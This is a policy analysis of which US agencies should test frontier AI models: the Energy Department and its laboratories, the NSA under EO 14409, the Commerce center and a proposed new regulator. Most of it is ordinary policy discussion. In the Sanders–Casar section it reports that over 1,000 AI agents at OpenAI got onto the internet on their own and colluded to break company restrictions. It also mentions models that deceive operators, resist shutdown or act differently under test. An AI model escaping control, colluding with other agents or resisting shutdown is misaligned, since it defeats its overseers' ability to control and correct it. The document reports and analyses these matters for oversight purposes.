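The test used more than 300 invented prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, it labeled 96.2% of the prompts correctly.

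Every error was a missed weapons query. The classifier missed 5.2% of those queries but mislabeled only 3.8% of all prompts, so weapons queries must have made up nearly three-quarters of the test (3.8 divided by 5.2). That leaves only about 80 or 90 harmless prompts. A classifier with a true false-alarm rate of 1% would have a better than 40% chance of labeling them all correctly. Nearly all real users mean no harm, so at that rate false alarms would far outnumber real warnings.

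The classifier's record with real users is therefore more informative. Anthropic ran it on a portion of Claude's traffic, where it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. A second tool, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly labeled these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red team, which did not know it was running. These results are encouraging, but Anthropic gives no error rate for real traffic.

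The project is good evidence that the department can turn secret knowledge into something a company can use. It is weaker evidence of how well the department can evaluate models, because Anthropic does not disclose in its account how much the models knew about weapons. The classifier catches dangerous conversations but does not measure how much a model could help someone who got past it.

The relationship also proved vulnerable to politics. In early 2026 Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the military use Claude without restrictions. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the department was reviewing all its Anthropic contracts and uses (*Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026). A government that stops using a developer's products still has reason to test them. Trump's June memorandum partly allows for this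 by letting agencies make exceptions for testing when they cut off a contractor.

### A biology experiment at Los Alamos

Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, has also tested AI models on biology. According to OpenAI's announcement, the laboratory formed an AI Risks Technical Assessment Group in 2024 and planned a study with the company of how models such as GPT-4o could help people with physical laboratory work, including through voice and vision.

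The resulting pilot study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), examined whether AI gives beginners practical skill. The researchers recruited Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology lab. Some could use an AI reasoning model, while a control group had only the internet. Participants had to insert supplied genetic material into *E. coli*, get the bacteria to make a particular small protein, and have a chemical analysis confirm the result. Los Alamos says the protein was insulin and reports that the study found ways AI can help novices carry out complex biological experiments, whether for beneficial or harmful purposes.

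This kind of test can measure practical skill, which question-and-answer benchmarks such as DualChem cannot. In biology, lack of skill often holds an untrained person back more than lack of knowledge. But the researchers warn that such studies can take months to plan and run, and a developer may have replaced the model by the time they finish. The method would be too slow for testing every model before release, but it suits an occasional check on whether the quicker benchmarks measure the right thing.

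The study also supports using the laboratories for a reason unrelated to nuclear secrets. It required biologists, a working laboratory, volunteers and a cooperative developer, and Los Alamos could bring all of these together. A university could do the same, so the study does not show that the department must be in charge.

More recent evidence is limited. The department's main AI page, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024, revised May 2026), mentions adversarial testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and for cyber threats to the power grid, but it names no models and gives no results. The department's public record is short compared with the more than 40 evaluations the Commerce center reports, although some of the department's work may be classified.

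### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

The most direct proposal for putting testing in the department is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), which Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced on September 29, 2025. The bill, which went to the Senate Commerce Committee, would give the department 90 days to set up an evaluation program. The program would offer standardized, classified testing, with red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers.

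Developers of the largest models would have to take part in the department's testing before releasing them. The Secretary of Energy could demand a model's code, training data and weights (its trained parameters). The weights are among the most sensitive things a company owns, because anyone with them and suitable computers can run the model.

Neither senator explained why the program should be in the Energy Department. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), a release from Senator Josh Hawley's office, Blumenthal said only that the bill would put "a federal entity" on the lookout. The description the sponsors gave Axios for *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* was no more specific. Supporters outside Congress also said little about this. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a warm review of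 the bill, praises the information the government would gain but does not discuss which department should receive it.

The bill most likely places the program in the Department of Energy because the department already has the cleared staff and guarded buildings needed for a program that runs classified tests and may take in model weights. A new agency would struggle to meet the bill's 90-day deadline. The four senators behind the 2024 framework listed Energy as an option for similar reasons, but *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan, shows that they chose Commerce for the bill that followed.

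Hawley and Blumenthal's bill leaves open whether Energy should run the program permanently. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Within 360 days of the bill's passage, the secretary would have to recommend a lasting system of oversight, which could include a new office in an existing agency, a new agency or more funding. Congress could therefore learn from real tests before creating an institution. But the department would have to judge whether someone else should take over its own program, and it may be reluctant to recommend that, since few agencies volunteer to give up work.

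Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, included an Energy program with the same name in her TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026 that would also make the Commerce center permanent. In her office's *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026), Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, supported the Energy program by citing an urgent need to strengthen the department's ability to test the most advanced systems for "strategic risks". That is closer to an argument than anything the sponsors of S. 2938 offered, but Colson assumes that the department is the right agency to strengthen.

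### A second testing program

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favors voluntary testing, questions that assumption in *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026). It sees no reason to duplicate the Commerce center, which already has relationships with developers and the national laboratories, and it notes that Blackburn's draft gives the Energy Department no new money for the work.

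Two programs need not duplicate each other if they test for different hazards. Biden's 2024 memorandum assigned nuclear risk to Energy and most other risks to Commerce, and it directed agencies to share their results with the Commerce center within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules. The foundation's complaint is much stronger against S. 2938 and the Blackburn draft, which would have Energy test for dangers that the center already studies. OpenAI's plan would avoid a second program by having the center borrow experts and classified computers from other agencies. That would work only if the department lent its best people even when its own weapons programs needed them.

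### Holding the weights

The foundation's other objection is about theft. Frontier model weights stored at the department would be an obvious target for hackers, who have breached its systems before. The foundation counts 159 successful intrusions between 2010 and 2014. In 2020 Russian intelligence got into business networks at the department and NNSA through SolarWinds, a software supplier. In July 2025 foreign hackers breached the Kansas City National Security Campus, an NNSA plant that makes roughly 80% of the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons.

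This record is a good reason not to keep weights on the department's ordinary networks. It is weaker evidence against using the classified networks, because they are separate and the SolarWinds intruders compromised business systems. The department could also test many models without keeping a copy. S. 2938 would let the secretary demand weights but not require it, so a cautious secretary could often accept supervised access on secure computers instead. Some tests, such as retraining a model to remove its refusals, need deeper access, though a developer could do that work under supervision. Congress could reduce the danger by limiting when the department may take custody of weights and how long it may keep them.

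### Commercial software and loss of control

The department has far more expertise in nuclear weapons than in chatbots, but S. 2938 would have it collect data on AI systems that deceive their operators or resist shutdown, and even on damage to civil liberties, competition and labor markets. Security clearances do little to help evaluators judge whether a model behaves well only because it has recognized a test. Biden's memorandum assigned tests of autonomous malicious behavior to the Commerce center, although its drafters knew what the laboratories could do.

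Rick Stevens, who ran computing research at Argonne National Laboratory, was seeking a large AI research program for the department in 2023, but he said the department "is probably not the right organization to be the lead on monitoring ...", Taylor reported. His remark was about supervising companies, so it does not rule out testing. But S. 2938 would combine testing with supervision to some degree, since a developer that refused to cooperate could not release its model and would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

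Defenders can reply that the laboratories employ many computer scientists and that no agency has long experience with loss of control. Scientists who build large models for research also learn much about how models fail. The department does plenty of this work through its Genesis Mission, an effort to speed up science with AI, which had 297 projects in its first year, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Still, building a model that predicts how plasma behaves teaches scientists little about a commercial agent that reads email and writes software. The Commerce center's two years of work with developers on their products are more relevant, and the department would need time or borrowed staff to catch up.

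### Contractors and scattered laboratories

Contractors run all but one of the 17 laboratories, so it might be unclear whether the contractor or the department was responsible for a testing mistake. If several laboratories tested models, each might use its own methods, and a developer could get different results from Los Alamos and Argonne. Developers would also have to deal with more people, and their secrets would be held in more places.

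Most of the Department of Energy's national laboratories are federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), non-government bodies that do research for a sponsoring agency and face limits on outside work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that these limits make such centers suitable assessors, because they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. Its examples work mainly for the Defense Department, but much of its reasoning applies to Energy's laboratories. However, the laboratories do collaborate with developers, as Los Alamos did with OpenAI, so they are not entirely separate from them.

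Congress could clear up most of the confusion by putting one federal office in charge of methods and final reports, while the laboratories carry out the tests. NNSA is the natural choice for nuclear risk. The choice is less obvious for other hazards, because the biologists, computer scientists and power-grid specialists are spread across laboratories that answer to different parts of the department. Having two laboratories test the same model would cost more, but their results could be checked against each other if both used the same scoring method.

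### Results that stay secret

Officials have a strong incentive to classify too much, because they can go to prison for publishing Restricted Data but usually face no penalty for withholding a harmless finding. This could seriously harm AI testing, since a business choosing a model or a scientist checking a method cannot use a classified report. The Commerce center's reports on DeepSeek were useful because anyone could read them.

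S. 2938 would do little to counter this habit. The program would give each developer a formal report and send Congress a plan, updated every year, that summarized its results. The bill does not require anyone to publish anything, even about labor markets or civil liberties, which rarely involve secrets. Outside assessments under the program would be classified as well.

The department's work shows that it can be more open. Los Alamos released its biology study, and NNSA let Anthropic publish the accuracy of the nuclear classifier without revealing the warning signs it is based on. A law that put testing in the department could require it to publish results by default for hazards that involve no classified information. For nuclear tests, the department could publish the model's name, the test date and whether the developer had fixed any serious problem, as long as cleared reviewers found that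 those facts revealed nothing sensitive.

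## The case for the NSA and other national-security agencies

President Trump gave the NSA a testing role by executive order (EO 14409), limited to cyber capabilities. The order followed a spring in which one company's model alarmed officials and two parts of his administration fought over who should test such models. Supporters argue that the NSA's hackers are the best judges of whether a model can break into networks, because they do it for a living. The main worry is that the NSA's hackers also want to use the models.

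### What attackers know about attacks

The NSA's director leads both its spying on foreign networks and its defense of the government's most sensitive systems. The director also commands US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. Before General Joshua Rudd's confirmation, the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) asked him to rank the director's roles.

Experience running cyber operations helps a tester interpret a model's score. A model that finds a flaw in a program has done only part of an attacker's work. The attacker must also reach the program, write code that exploits the flaw reliably, and avoid notice long enough to do damage. A tester who has run such operations knows which step usually stops an attacker and can check whether the model gets past it.

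The NSA also knows more than outsiders about what foreign hackers can already do, which gives testers a baseline. A model adds little danger if it offers an ability that many governments and criminal gangs already have, but releasing it could add much more if no known attacker has that ability. Civilian testers must estimate the baseline mostly from published reports of attacks. Some of what the agency learns reaches the public. In September 2026, for example, the NSA (2026) and other agencies warned that Chinese companies were distilling American models, or training their own models on the American models' outputs.

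Secure handling matters because a thorough cyber test can produce a list of unrepaired flaws in widely used software that a thief could exploit. The NSA has guarded networks and cleared staff for such material, but hackers have still obtained one of its attack tools, EternalBlue. They published the stolen tool in 2017, and within weeks the WannaCry attackers used it in an attack that disrupted British hospitals. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target.

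The best example for the NSA's supporters came late in 2026. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce center that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared China would steal the work. In December the NSA issued a public warning and guidelines for companies on upgrading their encryption.

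The NSA's code-breaking expertise plainly qualifies it to judge such news. But the companies also told the Commerce center, whose parent, NIST, sets the government's public encryption standards. VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to red-team the top models. He names no source, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the more than 40 evaluations the Commerce center had completed by May. He may be right about testing for the most advanced hacking and code-breaking abilities.

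### Mythos and the NSA's own tests

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but withheld it from public release because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model found more than 10,000 flaws unknown to software makers, across every major operating system and web browser, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organizations early access so they could find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers had similar tools.

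About 40 organizations received the model at first. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was one of them, even though its parent, the Defense Department, was calling Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The NSA's British counterparts said they had access through the UK's AI Security Institute, a civilian testing body.

NSA red teams used Mythos to look for weaknesses in the government's classified networks. In June Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said Rudd had told him that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that a US official later told a journalist at *The Economist* that Warner had misunderstood and that the work was a controlled exercise. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified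 US systems during a government test* (2026) cites an official who confirmed that the model found flaws within hours but did not claim that it exploited them that fast.

Even the milder account supports the case for the NSA, because very few testers can try a model on real classified networks, while any competent one can build a mock company network. The exercise is less useful as a measurement, because the result depends on how well defended the networks were and how much access and help the model had, and the government has disclosed neither. Secrecy also made the result easy to misstate, even for a senator who receives classified briefings.

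The testing depended on access that another department could cut off. On June 12 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security used export-control law to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company withdrew both models. Parts of the NSA then lost access to Mythos 5. According to the official who corrected Warner, the red teams also lost access to Mythos, because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing. The administration later lifted the restrictions.

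### The May dispute

Because of Mythos, some White House officials came to believe that the government needed a larger testing operation. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy from the White House, proposed putting a large evaluation center in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). ODNI coordinates the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, and does little spying or hacking of its own.

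The Commerce Department objected. In *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku of *The Washington Post* quote a person who called the dispute a "knife fight". Commerce officials argued that companies would stop cooperating voluntarily if spy agencies ran the tests, and that other countries would see the testing as a weapon. Some of them also said their center was better placed to do the work because it had already built an evaluation system and hired AI specialists, according to MEXC's summary of the Post's reporting, *White House 'knife fight' as Trump commerce officials battle national security aides* (2026). Some intelligence officials thought testing should be mandatory.

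The dispute soon affected the center's work. On May 8, three days after announcing its latest testing agreements, the center removed the announcement from its website. Uren (2026), in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, cites the Post's explanation that the White House was sensitive about it.

Members of Congress were less inclined to choose a side. Representative Jim Himes of Connecticut, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for the NSA not to have early access to the most capable hacking tools, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access*. He also wanted a role for Commerce. His argument supports giving the NSA access to the models, which is a weaker claim than saying it should be in charge of testing them.

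ODNI was an odd place to put the center. Under its previous director, Tulsi Gabbard, it had closed its centers for biosecurity and for cyber-threat intelligence, according to The Washington Times (2026). ODNI would have had to borrow most of its testers from the NSA and elsewhere, or compete with the Commerce center to recruit them.

Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 but canceled at the last minute, saying it could weaken America's lead in AI. The draft would have given the Commerce center a formal mandate, according to The Next Web. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) recounts that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, dropped his opposition after the White House cut the draft's review period from 90 days to 30. The order Trump signed on June 2 contained neither an ODNI center nor a mandate for Commerce, and the NSA gained the most from the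 compromise.

### Section 3 of the June order

Section 3 of EO 14409 covers frontier models. It gave officials 60 days, until August 1, to set up a classified test and a voluntary arrangement with developers. The text from the White House divides the work as follows:

| Task | Who does it | Whom they consult |
|---|---|---|
| Build and maintain the classified benchmark, and determine the threshold | Treasury; Defense, through the NSA; Homeland Security, through its cyber-defense agency, CISA | National Cyber Director; the president's science and technology adviser; Commerce, through NIST |
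| Make the determination about covered frontier models | The NSA director | National Cyber Director; the science and technology adviser; CISA's director; other Defense Department officials |
| Design the voluntary framework | The same three departments, with AI developers | The same officials as for the benchmark |
| Select trusted partners | Developers and the government together | Not specified |

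The process starts with the benchmark, which measures only advanced cyber capabilities. NIST's director advises on how to build it, so Commerce has some influence over the method. But Commerce is not on the list of officials the NSA director consults before making his determination, so the agency with the most experience testing unreleased models has no guaranteed say in that decision.

The wording leaves some doubt about whether the director sets the threshold, decides which models exceed it, or does both, and the later debate over independence depends partly on which is meant. He has the deciding role under any reading. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, points out that this lets the head of an intelligence agency make the final decision, where one might have expected a civilian body such as NIST to do so.

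Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would be covered. If it would be, the developer can offer the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". That release may come before the public one, although news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. For example, a developer could give the model to the government, then to selected banks and utilities, and only later to the public. The order also calls for rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, and on how the government may use a model it receives.

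The trusted partners are supposed to use their early access to strengthen critical infrastructure. Choosing them gives the government some influence over who gets a powerful model first, and early access has commercial as well as security value. The order does not provide criteria for choosing the partners.

Section 3 bars mandatory licensing, but agencies keep the powers they have under other laws. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce used export-control law to act against Anthropic. The NSA can therefore find a model dangerous but be unable to stop its release, while another department may have the power to restrict the model without relying on the NSA's tests.

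The order does not explain the surprising choice of Treasury as one of the leads, but banks are an obvious target for an AI-assisted attacker, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had met Anthropic's chief executive in April to discuss Mythos. The order also directs Treasury to form a clearinghouse, with help from the NSA and CISA, to coordinate efforts to find software flaws and distribute fixes. The Brennan Center doubts that Treasury has the expertise to lead on AI risks beyond banking.

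Section 3 does not mention the Energy Department, though the department could take part under a phrase about coordinating with other agencies "as appropriate". Since the benchmark covers only cyber, leaving out the government's nuclear specialists makes some sense. But the department's laboratories also study attacks on the power grid, and they have classified computers that could run the tests.

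### What existed after August 1

The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the framework by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The benchmark and the threshold are classified, and the White House kept the framework private even though it is unclassified. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them," an official told Axios.

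The next day the National Cyber Director's office went over the framework with more than a dozen companies, including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the leading developers, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Officials said open-weight models would not be part of the testing for now. The NSA can still download those models once they are public, but by then attackers can too, so the agency cannot warn anyone in advance.

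Smaller developers that were not at the meeting had to decide whether to join a program whose rules they could not read. Critics cited by Nolan (2026) warned that Washington might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. It was also unclear whether any foreign governments could qualify as trusted partners, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

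Government reviews began before there was a framework for them. In late June OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request, and officials approved access case by case, according to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. OpenAI released the model publicly on July 9. Later that month Google said it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. Semafor reported that the framework would probably mirror evaluations like these.

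On August 27 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, described a much larger ambition. "We want access to all the models," he said at an intelligence conference, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). He did not name the companies or disclose whether any had handed over an unreleased model. "Access" could mean anything from an ordinary subscription to a copy running on classified computers. His remarks do not show that the new program was running at the time.

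VandeHei reports that by December the NSA was scrutinizing unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slowing them, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several. He likens the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". He does not list the models or explain what legal authority, if any, the government had for each decision. If he is right, developers experience something closer to licensing than the ban on it in section 3 suggests.

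### An intelligence chief takes over AI policy

Until October, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick shared responsibility for the White House's dealings with AI developers, according to Yicai. On October 4, after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

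The new job covers much more than espionage. According to DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, Clayton leads broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the task force is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. Clayton is also not a career intelligence officer; he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, during Trump's first term.

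Clayton's appointment mainly changed who coordinates the work. EO 14409 still gives the determination to the NSA director, and the Commerce center still has its agreements with developers. But Clayton, who oversees the intelligence agencies, now also leads the administration's AI policy, so the NSA's findings have a short route to the president. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden role "almost certainly" influenced the choice of Clayton, which is plausible but is his inference. The national cyber director's May proposal would have put the testers in Clayton's office, but in October he received a say over policy and no testing center of his own.

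### CISA and the Pentagon's own testers

CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, defends civilian government networks and helps private operators protect theirs. Under the order, it is the main channel for getting test results to the people who must act on them. Besides helping to build the benchmark, CISA was to issue binding instructions to civilian agencies and help states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The NSA may know best what a model can break, but a county water utility is more likely to hear about it from CISA. That part of the plan therefore depends on CISA, which has lost about a third of its staff.

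The Defense Department has AI testers outside the NSA, notably in its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. They usually check whether a system the military may use works well enough for its mission, which differs from checking whether a company's public release would endanger anyone, although some of the methods overlap. Section 3 gives the office no role of its own, because the Secretary of Defense acts through the NSA director, but the office's staff could advise him as "other representatives" of the department. The office and the NSA were both early members of TRAINS, the Commerce center's taskforce.

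Trump's June memorandum assigns the Energy Department to help companies secure their models and also gives the NSA's AI Security Center a part in that work, according to the Congressional Research Service. The work protects models from theft, and it could also teach NSA staff in detail how a developer's systems work, which would help them test the models later.

### One kind of danger

The simplest objection to having the NSA test models is that hacking is only one of the hazards. Uren, a cybersecurity writer friendly to the intelligence agencies, thinks they should obviously take part in assessing models. But he notes that AI companies also worry about models helping with biological and chemical weapons, which is outside the NSA's expertise. He concludes that the intelligence agencies should not be solely responsible for model assessment.

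Supporters can point out that the order limits the NSA's benchmark to cyber and that the Commerce center continues to test for other risks. They can also argue that an agency that tests well for one risk may be more useful than one that tests adequately for all of them.

The reply works only if the results of the other tests have some effect. Under EO 14409, only cyber capabilities can make a model a covered frontier model. A model that gave excellent advice on growing a dangerous virus but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify, so the 30-day arrangement would not apply to it. The Commerce center could still test it under its own agreements, but the finding would play no part in the order's process. Kosiba's wish for access to every model also suggests that the NSA may not stay within its specialty.

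The government could use the NSA's skills without putting the agency in charge of testing. The Mythos case showed that a civilian institute in Britain can obtain a model and then give the intelligence agency access to it. TRAINS could play a similar role in the United States if the NSA lent it enough people. This would be slower than putting the NSA in charge, because each classified finding would have to pass between agencies. The people who understood a finding best would also not control what happened next.

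### A tester that is also a user

The NSA wants powerful models for its own work. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's cybersecurity chief expects AI to finish "much faster" the tasks that now take analysts days or weeks. *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Trump's June memorandum told security agencies to build "deep, proactive" ties with frontier companies. An evaluator that depends on a company's product may be reluctant to offend the company or tempted to keep a model's best abilities for itself.

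Some evidence suggests that the NSA is seriously interested in using Mythos offensively, though none of it establishes that the agency has attacked anyone with the model. About six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA by June to adapt Mythos for intelligence use, according to a *Financial Times* report summarized in Small Wars Journal (2026), which adds that nobody had confirmed offensive missions. Sources cited by Tom's Hardware said the work could extend to getting into Chinese and Iranian networks. An August *New York Times* report, relayed by Defense One, said the agency was evaluating how well Mythos could identify weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

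The conflict is sharpest when a test reveals a flaw in common software. A defender wants the maker to fix it immediately, but an intelligence agency may prefer to keep it secret so that it can use the flaw to break into foreign computers. The problem predates AI, and since 2017 the government has had a published process in which several agencies weigh disclosure against secrecy. A model that can find thousands of flaws would send far more cases through that process than its designers expected.

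Defenders of the NSA have two good answers. The agency's expertise comes from its offensive work, so a tester with no interest in attacking would also know less about attacks. And in the encryption case, the agency urged companies to replace vulnerable encryption even though weaker encryption would make its spying easier. But this is only one case, and the companies already knew about the flaw, so it does not settle how the agency would treat a flaw that only it knew about.

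Congress or the White House could reduce the conflict by writing down what the NSA may do with a model it receives for testing. The order calls for such terms, but they are presumably in the unpublished framework. A sensible rule would bar the agency from using a test copy for operations and make it buy a license like any other customer. A classified contract that Anthropic and the government were finalizing in May is a partial precedent. It was to let the NSA keep using the company's products, but not on Americans' data, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

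### Companies and foreign customers

Commerce officials predicted in May that companies would cooperate less with spy agencies, but so far the leading developers have not done so. Anthropic put engineers inside the NSA while it was in court against the NSA's parent department, and three companies volunteered news about encryption. All three approved of the NSA's public warning, according to VandeHei.

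The companies' cooperation may be partly due to pressure, since by summer they had seen what happened to Anthropic's models. It is also limited to companies with the lawyers and cleared staff to deal with a secret agency. Although OpenAI works with the NSA, it has asked Congress to give the main testing role to Commerce. Companies evidently accept the NSA as one tester but prefer another agency as the main one.

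The claim about foreign customers is harder to judge because it is a prediction and few of them have spoken publicly. A European bank might reasonably wonder whether the NSA had found a weakness in an American model and kept it for later use. That suspicion has a precedent from 2014, when NIST withdrew a random-number generator from its encryption guidance after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had weakened it. Testing by Commerce would not fully remove the suspicion, because the NSA also takes part in TRAINS.

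The biggest shock to foreign users in 2026 came from Commerce, whose export-control bureau ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two newest models. Customers abroad have reason to fear any American agency that can suddenly end their access to a model. Because the NSA's benchmark is classified, they and their governments also can't check whether a model passed for good reasons.

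## The case for a new AI regulator

None of the federal testing programs has the legal power to stop a company from releasing a model, whatever the tests find. Backers of a new regulator would give that power to an agency that only regulates AI. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, have made the most far-reaching proposal, a September 2026 bill that would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until the department was running. The case for letting a new agency decide whether models can be released is stronger than the case for having it test them, because it would have to borrow or hire many of its testers from the agencies that employ them now.

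### Why start a new agency

Existing agencies divide AI's dangers by subject. The NSA specializes in hacking and NNSA in nuclear weapons. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can punish a developer for lying about safety. No statute makes any agency responsible for loss of control. Yet one model can present all these dangers, and its developer releases it in a single step. Someone has to weigh an alarming biology result against a reassuring cyber result and decide on the model as a whole. EO 14409 doesn't assign that job to anyone because it covers only cyber capabilities.

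A new agency could also choose its own staff and set its own pay. Congress has let several financial regulators pay more than the ordinary federal scale, and an AI agency would need similar freedom to compete with AI developers for engineers. But Congress could give the Commerce center the same freedom, as OpenAI has asked, so pay alone is a weak reason to create a new agency.

A better argument for a new regulator is that staff whose only task was to prevent AI disasters would have fewer reasons to ignore a bad test result. Commerce officials also promote exports, and NSA officials also want to use the models they test. But a new regulator might develop an overly cautious culture, because the public more readily blames a regulator for allowing a disaster than for delaying a useful product.

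Many groups want binding rules but take no position on who should enforce them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and more than a dozen others in a September 16 letter to Senate leaders (ARI 2026). They asked for enforceable standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits, but named no agency.

### From Altman's testimony to the 2026 bills

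On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee and proposed a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could take the license away. He also wanted tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape, and audits by independent experts. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist on the same panel, suggested a cabinet-level organization. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred to regulate particular uses of AI and build on existing agencies.

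Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, who led the subcommittee, published a framework that September centered on an "independent oversight body." Developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, would need a license from it. To keep the license, they would have to test models before deployment, manage risks and report incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules. The senators did not specify who would appoint its head or how Congress would fund it.

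All three men have since proposed plans that use existing agencies. OpenAI's June 2026 plan relies on the Commerce center, and Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill (S. 2938) relies on the Energy Department, with a new agency as a later option. In September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

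### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on September 3, after a summer in which several companies admitted that their models had escaped control. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, describes a July case in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own, sent each other tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. A test just before release would have come too late to prevent this, which is a good argument for supervising development as well as sales.

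Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the plan, give the new agency these functions:

- monitoring frontier systems at every stage of their life for dangerous capabilities;
- supervising the removal of such capabilities, for instance the ability to subvert a shutdown command or carry out unauthorized cyberattacks;
- enforcing a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence, and supervising the destruction of any that exists.

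An Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board of experts would give the agency independent scientific and technical advice. According to the summary, the board would only advise, so the agency could approve a model over the board's objections.

The sponsors released the full bill on September 23. Its pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). That threshold is a tenth of the one in the 2024 Senate framework. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, a 2023 model, took about twice as many operations as the bill's threshold, so the pause would affect many companies well behind the frontier. It would begin immediately and end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

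After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

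The ban would be harder to apply than the pause, because the department could not identify a superintelligence simply by counting operations. The September 3 summary applies the term to any system that matches or exceeds human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, which might include models already on sale. The September 23 text is narrower and requires that a system beat humans in most domains or tasks. Both versions also include any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The department would have to turn these definitions into tests, and developers facing prison would have good reason to dispute those tests.

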